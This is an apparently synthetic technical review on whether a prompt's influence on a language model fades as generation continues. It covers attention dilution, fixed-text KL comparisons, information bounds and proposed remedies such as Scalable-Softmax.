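# Does a prompt lose its influence as a language model writes on, and does repeating it midway help?

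## How a prompt steers generation, and four meanings of "fading"

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, steered mostly by a prompt, which is an instruction, question, document or image that comes before the first generated word. The prompt usually appears once, while the output may run to thousands of words. Whether the prompt's influence weakens along the way, and whether repeating it midway helps, matters for chatbots that must keep to a role, for software agents that work for hours under constraints stated at the start, and for training methods that learn from text a model wrote under a prompt.

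Suppose a developer instructs a model to "answer only in French", and a user then asks in English for a long story. The model writes 2,000 tokens, a few pages. At the tenth token, the instruction is almost the only reason for the text to be in French. By the 1,500th, the model also has pages of French to continue from. Whether the instruction still matters at that point depends on what one measures.

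### From the prompt to the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next; a sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the generated tokens, the probability of a whole output is

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

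The prompt x appears in every factor, from the first to the two-thousandth. Nothing in the formula weakens its influence with distance, so any weakening must come from the text that accumulates alongside it or from how the network computes the factors.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the vector. This running sum, the residual stream, is the model's internal state at that token. Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every visible token j a score sⱼ for its relevance to the current token. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), and the head outputs the weighted sum of vectors computed from the visible tokens. Since the weights sum to one,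 a larger share for generated tokens leaves a smaller share for the prompt. After the last layer, another softmax converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

A common way to measure the distance between two such predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w)/Q(w)], summed over the vocabulary and expressed in bits. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. In an invented example, every token counts as either "French" or "English". If the first token is French with probability 0.9 under the instruction and 0.1 without it, the divergence is about 2.5 bits. After a page of French, the probabilities might be 0.9999 and 0.999, which gives a divergence of about 0.001 bits.

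### Four quantities that can fade

The attention share is the fraction of a head's weight that falls on the prompt's tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, track it for system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of P tokens would receive P/(P + t) of it after t generated tokens. A ten-token instruction would receive half the weight at t = 10 and half a percent at t = 2,000. This decline, which happens because more tokens share the weight, is called dilution. Real heads spread their weight unevenly, and weight is not the same as information. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found that in a trained model much of the weight on the prompt goes to the first token and to punctuation-like delimiters,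 which carry nothing specific to that prompt.

The prompt offset measures the trace a prompt leaves in the model's internal state. It is the difference between the residual streams of two runs at the same point in the text, say one run with the prompt "answer only in French" and one with "answer only in English". The text after the two prompts has to be identical. If the model generated freely, one run would contain a French story and the other an English one, and the states would differ simply because the texts do. Xiang therefore uses a fixed-text comparison, feeding the model the same human-written continuation after both prompts, so that any remaining difference must come from the prompts.

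The direct influence is how much the prompt still changes the next-token probabilities when the text so far is held constant. It is the same comparison, made at the output instead of inside the network. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had models write short poems about animals and then recomputed the probabilities of the same tokens under other prompts, including a request to rate the poem. Changing the prompt had the largest effect at the start, and the effect shrank as the poem grew, although in two of five models it stayed clearly larger than the effect of rewording the original request. If the offset between the final states is close to zero, the direct influence must be too, but a larger offset may barely affect the output.

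Finally, adherence is whether the text does what the instruction asks, and readers can judge it from the output alone. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", Li and colleagues asked the chatbot a test question at successive points in a conversation and used a language-detection program to estimate the probability that the reply was in French. Drift is a decline in such a score as the conversation or output gets longer. Li and colleagues observed both drift and a falling attention share, but they described this as co-occurrence, not as proof that one causes the other.

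### Why French can outlast the instruction

In the product formula, the prompt affects a late token in two ways. It is an input to every factor, which is the direct influence just defined. It also shaped the earlier tokens, which are inputs to the later factors. This text-carried influence doesn't require access to the instruction. For example, someone given the first three pages of the story without the instruction would also continue in French.

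So at token 1,500 the attention share, the offset and the direct influence may all be close to zero while adherence is perfect. Adherence can also be poor when the direct influence is large. Suppose a long English conversation precedes the reply, and the instruction raises the probability of a French opening from 1% to 30%. The direct influence is then more than one bit, but the reply will still usually be in English.

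Xiang tested the text-carried route on two small models. Each model wrote 32 free continuations of every prompt, and a simple classifier tried to tell which of two prompts had produced the output, using only word counts from a short window of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it still identified the prompt's language with an accuracy of 0.81 for one model and 0.84 for the other, against 0.5 for guessing. When both prompts were instead followed by the same fixed continuation, the internal trace of the language difference decayed about as fast as that of a single changed word. The experiment covers only three scenes, so the accuracies are rough, but the contrast is what one would expect if the generated text were carrying the language.

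The text already written doesn't always keep the output in the same language, though. In one of the two models, between 4 and 11 of the 32 continuations per scene switched language. Once a French story contains an English paragraph, the text also steers the model towards English, so the instruction has to steer it back to French. This matters in practice for small models. In another of Xiang's tests, only 31% of one small model's 2,048-token outputs were French throughout, despite the instruction "answer only in French".

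A tiny direct influence can therefore still matter. In the invented example above, the instruction cut the risk of an English token from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a difference of about 0.001 bits. If those risks stayed constant for 2,000 tokens, the story would have an 82% chance of containing no English tokens with the instruction and 14% without it. Xiang proves that, under certain conditions on the network, the direct influence on any single token tends to zero as the text grows. But Xiang also notes that the sum of the bounds for successive tokens grows without limit, so the proof does not rule out a cumulative effect.

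How well a model keeps following a prompt also depends heavily on the kind of instruction. An instruction to use a particular language, verse form or bullet points shows in every line, so the text already written reinforces it. An instruction such as "Close with the word *fin*" doesn't show in the story until the end, so the model has to rely on what it can still draw from the prompt, either by attending to it directly or through traces in the internal states of later tokens.

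### Two neighbouring problems

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may drop the oldest part, which is called truncation. If the instruction is dropped, it can influence later output only through the remaining text it has already shaped. The kind of fading this report examines happens while every token of the prompt is still available.

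Models also tend to use a fact less reliably when it lies in the middle of a long input than when it lies near either end. This weakness depends on where the fact is in the input, and it can affect even the first word of an answer. Fading with distance depends on the token position, which is the number of tokens the model has generated since the end of the conditioning context (the instruction, document, image or other material that steers the output). The two can occur together, since an instruction from an early message ends up in the middle of the input as a conversation goes on.

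### Where the question comes from

The choice between supplying context once and supplying it repeatedly is older than the transformer. In 2014 several groups built translation systems from two recurrent networks, which read or write a sequence one word at a time and store what they retain in a state vector of fixed size. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), an encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, which became the starting state of the decoder, the network that wrote the translation. The decoder received nothing more from the source. Distance was already a concern. Feeding in the source sentence backwards, which placed its first words close to the first words of the translation, raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6.

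Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, gave their decoder the summary vector again at every word. This is an early form of re-injection, which means supplying context again after generation has begun. But when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, tried a decoder of this type on long sentences, two of their example translations started correctly and then departed from the source, one of them after about 30 words. In the other, a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker" became, in French, a right based on "his state of health". Since the decoder received the summary at every step, the more likely cause was the summary itself, which had to fit a sentence of any length into a fixed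 number of values.

Their remedy was attention, in which the decoder computed new weights over all the source words for each word it generated and used them to mix information from the source. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The weights covered only the source sentence and summed to one, so the growing translation could not take weight away from the source. Today's chatbots place the prompt and output in a single sequence under a single softmax, and dilution is possible only with this arrangement.

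In image captioning, repeating the input can even do harm. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) supplied the image only once, before the first word, because a network that received it at every word exploited noise in the image, overfitted and gave worse results. *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2018) measured how the image's influence changed from word to word. It kept a caption fixed, swapped its image for a very different one and recorded how much the internal state and the next-word prediction changed. It also computed how sensitive each word's probability was to the image. Sensitivity was lower at the last noun of a nine-word caption than at the first, even in a design that kept the image outside the recurrent state, where it could not be lost from memory. In that design, sensitivity probably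 fell because the words so far had become more useful for predicting the next one. The decline was steeper in a design that supplied the image only as the starting state, which suggests that some memory of the image was also lost. The design that received the image with every word depended on it least throughout.

The problem became clear with longer texts. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected about 300,000 stories from an online forum, averaging 734 words, along with the short premises that had inspired them. Standard models trained on these pairs wrote fluently but gave "little attention to the writing prompt". Dilution cannot explain this, because the convolutional models among them had a separate attention mechanism for the premise. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that nearby words predict the next word far more easily than a premise does,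 so the network learns to use the nearby words and neglects the premise. They therefore trained a second model on top of a finished first one to learn what the first had missed, and human judges then matched stories to premises 7% more accurately.

To check how much a model depended on the premise, they also computed a story's probability under its true premise and under nine random ones, and counted how often the true premise gave the highest probability. This is a fixed-text comparison, but it gives only one result per story. Finding where in the story the premise stops mattering requires making the same comparison for each token.

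## The prompt's effect on the next token when the text is held fixed

A fixed-text comparison can give a separate value for every token. With x and x′ for the two prompts and h for the text that follows both of them so far, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, the direct influence at position t is the KL divergence

Dₜ = D( p(· | x, h) ‖ p(· | x′, h) ),

where the dot stands for every token that could come next. The text h has to be the same on both sides, since predictions after two different texts would differ even in a model that had lost all access to its prompt.

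*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same logic to a model's internal states. It generates one response under a neutral system prompt, feeds it back after each of two opposed system prompts, and verifies that the response tokens are identical in both runs. Whatever still differs in the internal states is "a difference in what the model was told about the speaker". However, the two prompts usually differ in length too, which could account for some of the effect.

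The meaning of Dₜ also depends on who wrote the shared text. If the model wrote it under x, the sum of Dₜ over all positions, averaged over many such texts, equals the expected log ratio of the text's probability under x to its probability under x′. This sum is the average total evidence in the text that the prompt was x rather than x′, and each Dₜ is the part from one position. Xiang used human-written text unrelated to either prompt, so Dₜ can't be interpreted this way there. It instead measures how much of a prompt's effect remains when nothing in the text repeats it.

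### A hundred tokens of poetry

In the poem experiment of Marklová and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no chat training, wrote 100 tokens of verse about each of 1,089 animals or pairs of animals after the prompt "Please write a poem about …". Rewording the request as "I would like you to write a poem about …" changed the probability of a token in the finished poem by 0.010 on average, and replacing it with a request to rate the poem changed it by 0.034. These figures cover only the token the model picked, so they exclude shifts in probability among the alternatives, which a KL divergence would include.

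To describe the change with position, they fitted a curve to tokens 10 to 100, leaving out the erratic first few. For the rating request the average gap at position x was

0.0427 · exp(−0.0083x) + 0.0016.

The first term halves about every 84 tokens, and the second is the level the gap would never go below. The curve falls from 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. The corresponding curve for rewording the prompt falls from about 0.010 to 0.008, so at the end of the poem the rating request still had more than twice the effect of rewording.

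A hundred tokens are enough to establish that the prompt's effect on the next token shrinks within a few lines. It shrank in all five models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The curves for rating and rewording moved closer together in all of them except gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The half-life of 84 tokens is best read as a description of one fit. A hundred tokens can't show where the decline ends. When Marklová and colleagues ran the same model and pair of prompts again as part of a larger experiment, the fit gave a half-life of 33 tokens and a floor of 0.018. Extended to token 1,000, the first curve predicts a gap of 0.0016 and the second a gap eleven times as large. Across all twelve pairs of a writing prompt and a rating prompt, the fitted half-lives ranged from 12 to 77 tokens, and the paper calls the behaviour of these parameters "relatively chaotic". The exponential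 form is also an assumption. Xiang found that the prompt offset decays roughly as a power law, which has no fixed half-life. A power law drawn through the first curve's values at tokens 10 and 100 would predict a gap of 0.010 at token 1,000.

The experiment is also limited because every prompt in it names the animal. It shows a fading effect from asking the model to rate instead of write, but it doesn't test how long the word "rabbit" in the prompt goes on affecting a poem about a rabbit.

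### When the text already says it

A prompt's effect on the next token can shrink even if the model retains the prompt perfectly, because the text comes to supply the same information. Suppose a story is about either the sea or the desert, and one prompt sets the odds of a sea story at 9:1 while another sets them at 1:9. Before the first token, the probability of a sea story is 0.9 under one prompt and 0.1 under the other, a gap of 0.8. Now suppose the same ten tokens follow both prompts, and each is twice as likely in a sea story as in a desert story. By Bayes' rule, each token doubles the odds, so ten tokens multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The odds become 9,216:1 and about 114:1, or probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.991, and the gap falls to about 0.009. If "harbour" has a 5% chance of coming next in a sea story and no chance in a desert story, switching prompts changes its probability by four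 percentage points at first and by about 0.04 percentage points after ten tokens.

In this calculation, the prompt still changes the odds by the same factor as at the start. The odds under the first prompt are 81 times the odds under the second, but both probabilities are now so close to one that they barely differ. If the next ten tokens were equally strong evidence for the desert, the odds would return to 9:1 and 1:9, and the gap between the probabilities would return to 0.8. A direct influence close to zero may therefore mean that the prompt is redundant for the moment and would matter again if the text drifted away from it.

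Real models reveal their prompts quickly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a model trained to reconstruct a hidden prompt from another model's next-token probabilities, recorded over up to 23 generation steps. A few steps were enough to recover much of the prompt, although words such as "felt" and "afraid" emerged only later. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to echo what they were asked, with base models repeating it verbatim and chat models paraphrasing it. The reconstruction used probabilities that an ordinary reader never sees, so the text alone would reveal somewhat less.

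Text also becomes easier to predict as it goes on. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorted the tokens of long responses into 20 groups by position, and the average log-probability rose steadily from the first group to the last. Once a token is almost certain under both prompts, switching prompts can't change its probability by much. This alone would make a curve like that of Marklová and colleagues fall.

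Such a curve would also fall if the prompt were losing its influence inside the network, and a fixed-text comparison on the model's own writing can't distinguish that from redundancy. Unrelated human text is a better test, since it gives little evidence about which prompt came before it. The trace that Xiang measured inside the network faded on that text too, so redundancy is probably not the whole explanation. This test is still imperfect, because a model may treat a page of unrelated text as a sign that the subject has changed.

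An instruction about the story's last word never becomes redundant in this way, because the earlier text doesn't reveal that word. If one prompt is "end with the word amber" and the other is "end with the word copper", the direct influence stays near zero for thousands of tokens and then jumps at the last word. If the model gives the requested word a probability of 0.9 and the other word 0.001, the divergence at that token is nearly nine bits. This jump would hardly change an average over the whole story, and an experiment that stops every poem at 100 tokens may never reach it.

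### A budget of information

Over a long output, redundancy puts a ceiling on how much a prompt can add per token. Pick a prompt X at random from a known set and let the model write Y₁, …, Y_T. The conditional mutual information I(X; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the prompt reduces the uncertainty about token t for someone who has already read everything before it. It is equally the amount that token t reveals about the prompt. The second reading gives the ceiling. Adding up what each token reveals gives what the whole text reveals, which can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the prompt, its entropy H(X):

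Σₜ I(X; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) = I(X; Y₁, …, Y_T) ≤ H(X).

With 1,024 equally likely prompts, H(X) is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Over 5,000 tokens, the prompt's effect can therefore average at most 0.002 bits per token, however good the model's memory is.

This number is an average over positions, so it doesn't imply that the prompt's influence declines gradually. If each of the 1,024 prompts specifies a different one-token last word and the model always produces it, the first 4,999 tokens may carry no information about which prompt was used, while the last token carries all ten bits.

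Nor does the number limit what would happen if someone swapped the prompt. Written as a divergence, each term of the sum is

I(X; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) = E[ D( p(· | X, h) ‖ p̄(· | h) ) ],

where E is an average over prompts and the texts they produce, and p̄ is a mixture of the predictions under all the prompts, each weighted by how probable that prompt is given the text so far. Once the text has exposed its prompt, nearly all the weight in the mixture lies on that prompt, and the divergence is close to zero. A rival prompt that the text has ruled out contributes almost nothing to the mixture. Its own prediction can still be completely different.

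An extreme case shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, "use mostly short words" and "use mostly long words". Each word is short with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, regardless of the earlier words. If each word is one token, swapping the prompts changes the prediction by about 2.5 bits at every token, or more than 12,000 bits over 5,000 tokens. The budget is one bit, and a reader has used up practically all of it after a couple of dozen words. Adherence doesn't fall, since nine words in ten follow the instruction throughout.

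When its conditions hold, Xiang's theorem rules out a constant effect of this kind in the long run, but its bound is too loose to limit the effect at ordinary lengths. Xiang's measurements of Pythia-160m, a small research model, imply that the bound becomes restrictive only when the text is far more than ten million times as long as the prompt.

For models that answer questions about images, *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses the same identity to interpret the divergence between predictions with and without the image as the information the image adds about the next token. The match is exact only if the prediction without the image equals p̄, the mixture of predictions over all the images that might have been there. Otherwise, the divergence is larger, on average, than the information the image supplies.

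### Longer outputs

The budget implies that a long text must carry little information about the prompt per token on average, but it doesn't show how evenly that information is spread. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how little of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They took documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including stories from the writing forum that Fan and colleagues had used, and hid everything except the last few dozen tokens. Then they widened the visible window until the model again ranked the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the next most likely token. In 75 to 80% of cases, 96 tokens or fewer were enough, so the model could predict the correct token without seeing the start of the document.

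The share overstates how often a short context is enough, however, because Vakilian and colleagues tested only tokens that the models had predicted correctly and confidently. That leaves out the uncertain positions, where a prompt has the most room to change the prediction. They also measured how much context was needed to keep the whole probability distribution close to its full-context version. Short windows still usually sufficed under a loose threshold, but under a stricter one the required lengths were spread far more evenly, and some tokens needed almost the entire text.

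Other experiments find the same decline with position when the context is an image. In both *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) and *CRoPS* (2026), the difference between predictions with and without the image drops sharply as the output grows. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) found that after about 30 tokens, the image on average hardly changed which word ranked first. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports weaker updates at late positions when a model learns from a copy of itself that is given extra context.

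These averages can hide how unevenly the effect is spread across positions. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of long outputs. It follows reasoning traces, the working that some models write before an answer, for up to 8,192 tokens. The study used three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained to imitate that larger model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues left the prompt alone and changed only the first token of the reasoning, for example from "Okay" to "First", while keeping every later token the same. At each position they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69 to 82% of the total. The peaks were larger and closer together near the beginning,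 but they still occurred much later, separated by long stretches with very little divergence.

The prompt probably affects some tokens much more than others. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) compares one model's predictions on the same text with and without additional visual context. The predictions differ mainly on words for places, objects and quantities, and hardly at all on function words. The end of an answer may also be sensitive to the prompt. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning had changed models' predictions on competition mathematics problems. The average change was largest at the start of the response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again near the end, where the predictions determine the answer's format and when the response stops. The study compares two models rather than two prompts, so it is only an analogy, but an instruction about the last word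 would also take effect at the end.

A few sensitive positions can have large consequences. Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of a reasoning trace, replaced the first token, kept the other 199, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the smallest model wrote another 1,461 tokens on average when the trace began with "Okay" or "Alright". When the first token was replaced with "To", it wrote only another 419, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The effect was much weaker on programming tasks, where the remaining reasoning was 5 to 13% shorter. Since tokens 2 to 200 were identical, the difference had to begin as a direct influence of the first token. After that, the two texts could diverge, and the new text could carry the difference further.

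In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept "First" at the beginning of the trace. Wherever the divergence exceeded a set threshold, they drew the next token from what the model would have predicted if the trace had begun with "Okay". They did this at 0.8 to 9.4% of positions, depending on the model, the problem set and the threshold, which made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. So an influence that is negligible at more than 90% of positions can still greatly change how long a model reasons.

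An opening word is not a prompt, and it may work as a learned cue for a style of reasoning, with effects that a typical instruction lacks. None of the experiments described here swaps an ordinary text prompt and measures the effect over thousands of generated tokens in a large model. But Liu and colleagues did find one way that text at the start can keep influencing later tokens. The sensitive positions tended to attend more to the first token than other positions did. Blocking that attention at the sensitive positions alone reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" traces by 51 to 96% on two sets of mathematics problems.

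## How much attention the prompt receives as the text grows

If an attention head spread its weight evenly over P prompt tokens and t generated tokens, the prompt would receive P/(P + t) of the attention. For a 200-token prompt, that share would fall from 50% at t = 200 to 2.4% at t = 8,000.

### How long a higher score can hold off dilution

Trained heads score some tokens far above others. To allow for this, let r be the average of exp(s) over the prompt's tokens, divided by the same average over the generated tokens. The softmax formula then gives the prompt the share

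rP / (rP + t).

If each prompt token scores higher than each generated token, the prompt counts as if it were r times as long, where r is the exponential of the score advantage. An advantage of 2.3 makes r about 10, and the 200-token prompt still has 20% of the attention weight after t = 8,000 generated tokens. With a constant r, though, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. Holding it at 50% would take an advantage of ln(t/P), where P is the prompt length. That is zero at t = 200 and 3.7 at t = 8,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes a lemma that gives the same result for a single relevant token among N, where any fixed advantage eventually becomes too small and the advantage has to grow like ln N.

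Such an advantage grows slowly, but it can't grow forever. Most current models rescale each token's vector to a fixed length before computing scores, so once training has fixed the weights, every score lies between −B and B for some constant B. That limits r to e^(2B), and Xiang proves that the prompt's share can't exceed

P·e^(2B) / (P + t).

The proof also works if 2B is replaced with Δ, the gap between the highest and lowest scores a head computes for one token. In Pythia-160m before training, Xiang found a typical Δ of about 2, which caps a 200-token prompt's share of attention at about 18% at t = 8,000. After training, the typical Δ was 17 to 18 in the first three layers and higher in the deep layers, so the bound is too loose to matter at practical lengths.

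r can also change as the text grows. Each new token produces its own scores, so a head could give almost no weight to "Close with the word *fin*" for most of a story, then give it most of the weight at the end. Training can also keep attention on part of the context throughout. One experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) added 500 trained vectors to a model's context for a labelling task. These vectors held between 90 and 95% of the attention during generation, while the written instruction's share fell to 3.3%.

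### Measurements that disagree

Some measurements come close to the simple formula. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, Xiang found that attention to the prompt fell in proportion to 1/t on average up to token 2,048. If the formula held exactly, the prompt's share multiplied by P + t would be constant. From token 64 onwards, it stayed between 6 and 11. Xiang's prompts were roughly 30 tokens long, so uniform attention would have made this product about 30. This layer therefore gave the prompt between a fifth and a little over a third of an equal share.

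The share fluctuated by about 30% around the 1/t trend. Exact dilution would halve it each time the text doubled in length, but it fell by about 25% between tokens 128 and 256 and by about 62% between tokens 512 and 1,024. Xiang suspects that the rotary position encoding is the cause. It rotates the vectors used to compute each score by angles that depend on their positions, and the rotated components may partly cancel at some distances, but Xiang has not tested this. In the second layer, the product rose from 12 to 17 between tokens 128 and 2,048, so attention there declined slightly more slowly than 1/t.

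*LaPA²* (2025) tracked attention to a control prefix, a fixed-length context placed before the prompt to steer the output. Within a single generation, the measurements fit well to a curve of the form C/(t + D), the shape that a constant r predicts.

Li and colleagues found a different pattern in LLaMA2-7B. They tracked the system prompt's share of attention in a single head, one of the model's 1,024, through 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would fall with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

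Dilution by new tokens could explain part of the plateau. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 200-token reply after 2,000 tokens of conversation would reduce the prompt's share by only 9%, which may look flat on a plot. But a user message of the same length would reduce it by about as much, so this dilution can't explain why the losses occurred between replies.

Li and colleagues point out that writing one reply is technically the same as continuing any text, which suggests that a prompt might lose no attention during a long uninterrupted output. Their data can't establish this, because the whole conversation had to fit into 4,096 tokens and individual replies were probably a few hundred tokens at most. The results from Qwen and *LaPA²* also show that a plateau isn't universal, and a single attention head is weak evidence about the other 1,023.

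Training also affects how much attention the prompt receives. Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which developers had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, but that share still declined over the conversation.

### The cone argument

To explain the plateau, Li and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified transformer. The theorem uses a convex cone, a set of vectors that contains every sum of its members with positive weights. They assume that the vectors of the prompt's tokens lie in or near a narrow cone with few dimensions, and that the matrices each head applies to these vectors never move them out of it. The simplified model has no normalisation or feed-forward layers, and it uses its final vector directly as the next token's vector, whereas a real model would choose a token from its vocabulary.

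Attention weights are always positive, so each step of this model adds vectors from the cone with positive weights, and the result stays in or near the cone. Text the model writes therefore stays in the same region as the prompt, while the vectors for a user's words can point in any direction and widen the cone. On this account, attention to the prompt holds steady during a reply and drops after a user message.

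The theorem constrains only the directions of the vectors, not how attention is divided among them. If every token had the same vector, all the assumptions could hold, yet every score would be equal and the prompt's share would fall as P/(P + t) without leveling off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compare only the cones and don't track how the tokens are distributed inside them.

The result for user messages also relies on conditions far from those in real conversations. If user tokens pointed in random directions, slightly more than 4D of them would almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space, where D is the length of the model's vectors. For LLaMA2-70B, with D = 8,192, that is more than 32,000 tokens, eight times what the model can process at once. Fewer tokens would still widen the cone, and real messages aren't random. The argument gives a reason to expect user text and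 model text to have different effects, but it doesn't imply the plateau.

### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, treat falling attention to the prompt as one of three warning signs that an output is deteriorating. They combine the three into a Fatigue Index, which a program can compute as the model writes:

FIₜ = 0.40 · (1 − Aₜ) + 0.25 · dₜ + 0.35 · eₜ.

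Aₜ is the final layer's attention to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over heads. The drift term dₜ is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt, scaled and capped at one. The last term is zero while the entropy of the model's next-token prediction is between 3.8 and 5.0, and rises towards one as the entropy moves outside this range.

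Marwah and colleagues describe attention to the prompt as decaying as the model writes, but their clearest measurement compares inputs of different lengths. Over 60 generated tokens, attention to the prompt stayed near zero with an input of 1,446 tokens and was much higher with one of 192. Attention spread evenly over all tokens would produce a similar contrast before the model had written anything. The first 64 tokens would receive 33% of the attention in the short input and 4.4% in the long one, and 60 generated tokens would lower these shares only to 25% and 4.2%. The measurement therefore mostly shows that the rest of a long input dilutes attention to its beginning.

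The abstract reports a correlation of 0.94 with repetition and an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting task degradation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Marwah and colleagues ran their main tests on OPT-2.7B, a model from 2022, which answered 27,405 questions from three datasets in at most 120 tokens each. In the detailed results, the index's correlation with repetition was lower than in the abstract, at 0.82 to 0.86 over the whole output and only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. On one of the datasets, its AUROC for detecting the most repetitive quarter of outputs was 0.976. These tests measure repetition, not task accuracy or adherence to an instruction.

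The paper also compares drift and entropy, but not attention, across nine models. These models have 1 to 13 billion parameters and come from the Falcon, TinyLlama, OPT, BLOOM, StableLM and Llama 2 families, but they do not include OPT-2.7B.

Most of the index's ability to detect repetition appears to come from entropy and drift. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.954 and drift alone 0.929, while attention alone had 0.307. A value below 0.5 means that the most repetitive outputs tended to have more attention on the prompt than the others, so the attention term, which has the largest weight, tends to give them lower scores. The index can still work if attention to the prompt is close to zero in most outputs, because the term then adds about 0.40 to most scores and barely changes their order.

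Entropy also has a built-in advantage in this test, because once a model repeats a phrase, the next word is easy to predict, which lowers the entropy. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say they chose the weight on attention for its expected connection to instruction-following, not for its ability to detect repetition. These experiments don't test whether that connection exists.

### Attention sinks, and why weights can mislead

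A head must distribute its full weight among the visible tokens, even when none of them is useful. A token that collects this surplus weight, often the first one in the text, is called an attention sink. Sinks develop during training. In the layers of Pythia-160m that Xiang tracked, the first token had at most 0.3% of the weight until training step 1,000, but by the end of training it had about 9% in the seventh layer. Barbero and colleagues, whom Xiang cites, argue that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing the vectors of different tokens too much.

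A sink inside the prompt can hide dilution. Suppose the first token always takes 9% of the weight and all the others share the rest equally. A 200-token prompt then gets 54% of the weight at t = 200 and 11% at t = 8,000, while the share going to its other 199 tokens falls from 45% to 2.2%. In a head with a stronger sink, the prompt's total could look almost flat while the instruction lost nearly all its attention. This might explain some of the plateau in LLaMA2-7B, though not the drops between replies. The Fatigue Index has a similar weakness, since the 64 tokens it tracks include the first one.

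Even without sinks, a small weight on a large vector can contribute more to a head's output than a large weight on a small one. The prompt can also affect late tokens indirectly, because early generated tokens take in information from it that later tokens can pick up without attending to the prompt. Xiang tested whether attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt offset faded in Pythia-160m, and found that it did so only around training steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, attention to the prompt didn't capture the indirect route, and afterwards sinks made up too much of the weight.

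Blocking attention is a better test of whether it matters than measuring it. In another experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, a model received 20 trained vectors as extra context. Attention to them peaked at 25% in the seventh layer and was only 2% in the last, so someone measuring only the last layer, as the Fatigue Index does, would conclude that they hardly mattered. Yet when the researchers blocked access to the vectors, accuracy fell back to the level the model reached without them. Xiang's test of dilution also changes attention directly, by raising the prompt's scores to cancel the dilution.

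*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports how attention is divided between the system prompt, distracting material and the target problem while a model solves that problem. It presents dilution within a single response as a structural limit of standard attention, because later reasoning steps have to attend to all the earlier ones. Softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, but that weight can be too small to have any effect, so the division of attention alone can't establish that the earlier text caused an error.

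### Changing the softmax

If dilution comes from adding more terms to the softmax, one remedy is to sharpen the softmax as the text grows. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by s·ln n, where n is the number of visible tokens and s is a constant that each head learns. A score z then contributes n^(sz) to the sum instead of e^z.

In Nakanishi's example, one token scores 3 and all the others score −2. An ordinary softmax gives the high-scoring token 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. With s = 0.43, Scalable-Softmax gives it more than 99.9% in both cases. Under Scalable-Softmax, a token keeps nearly all the weight in a long text if it scores more than 1/s above every other token.

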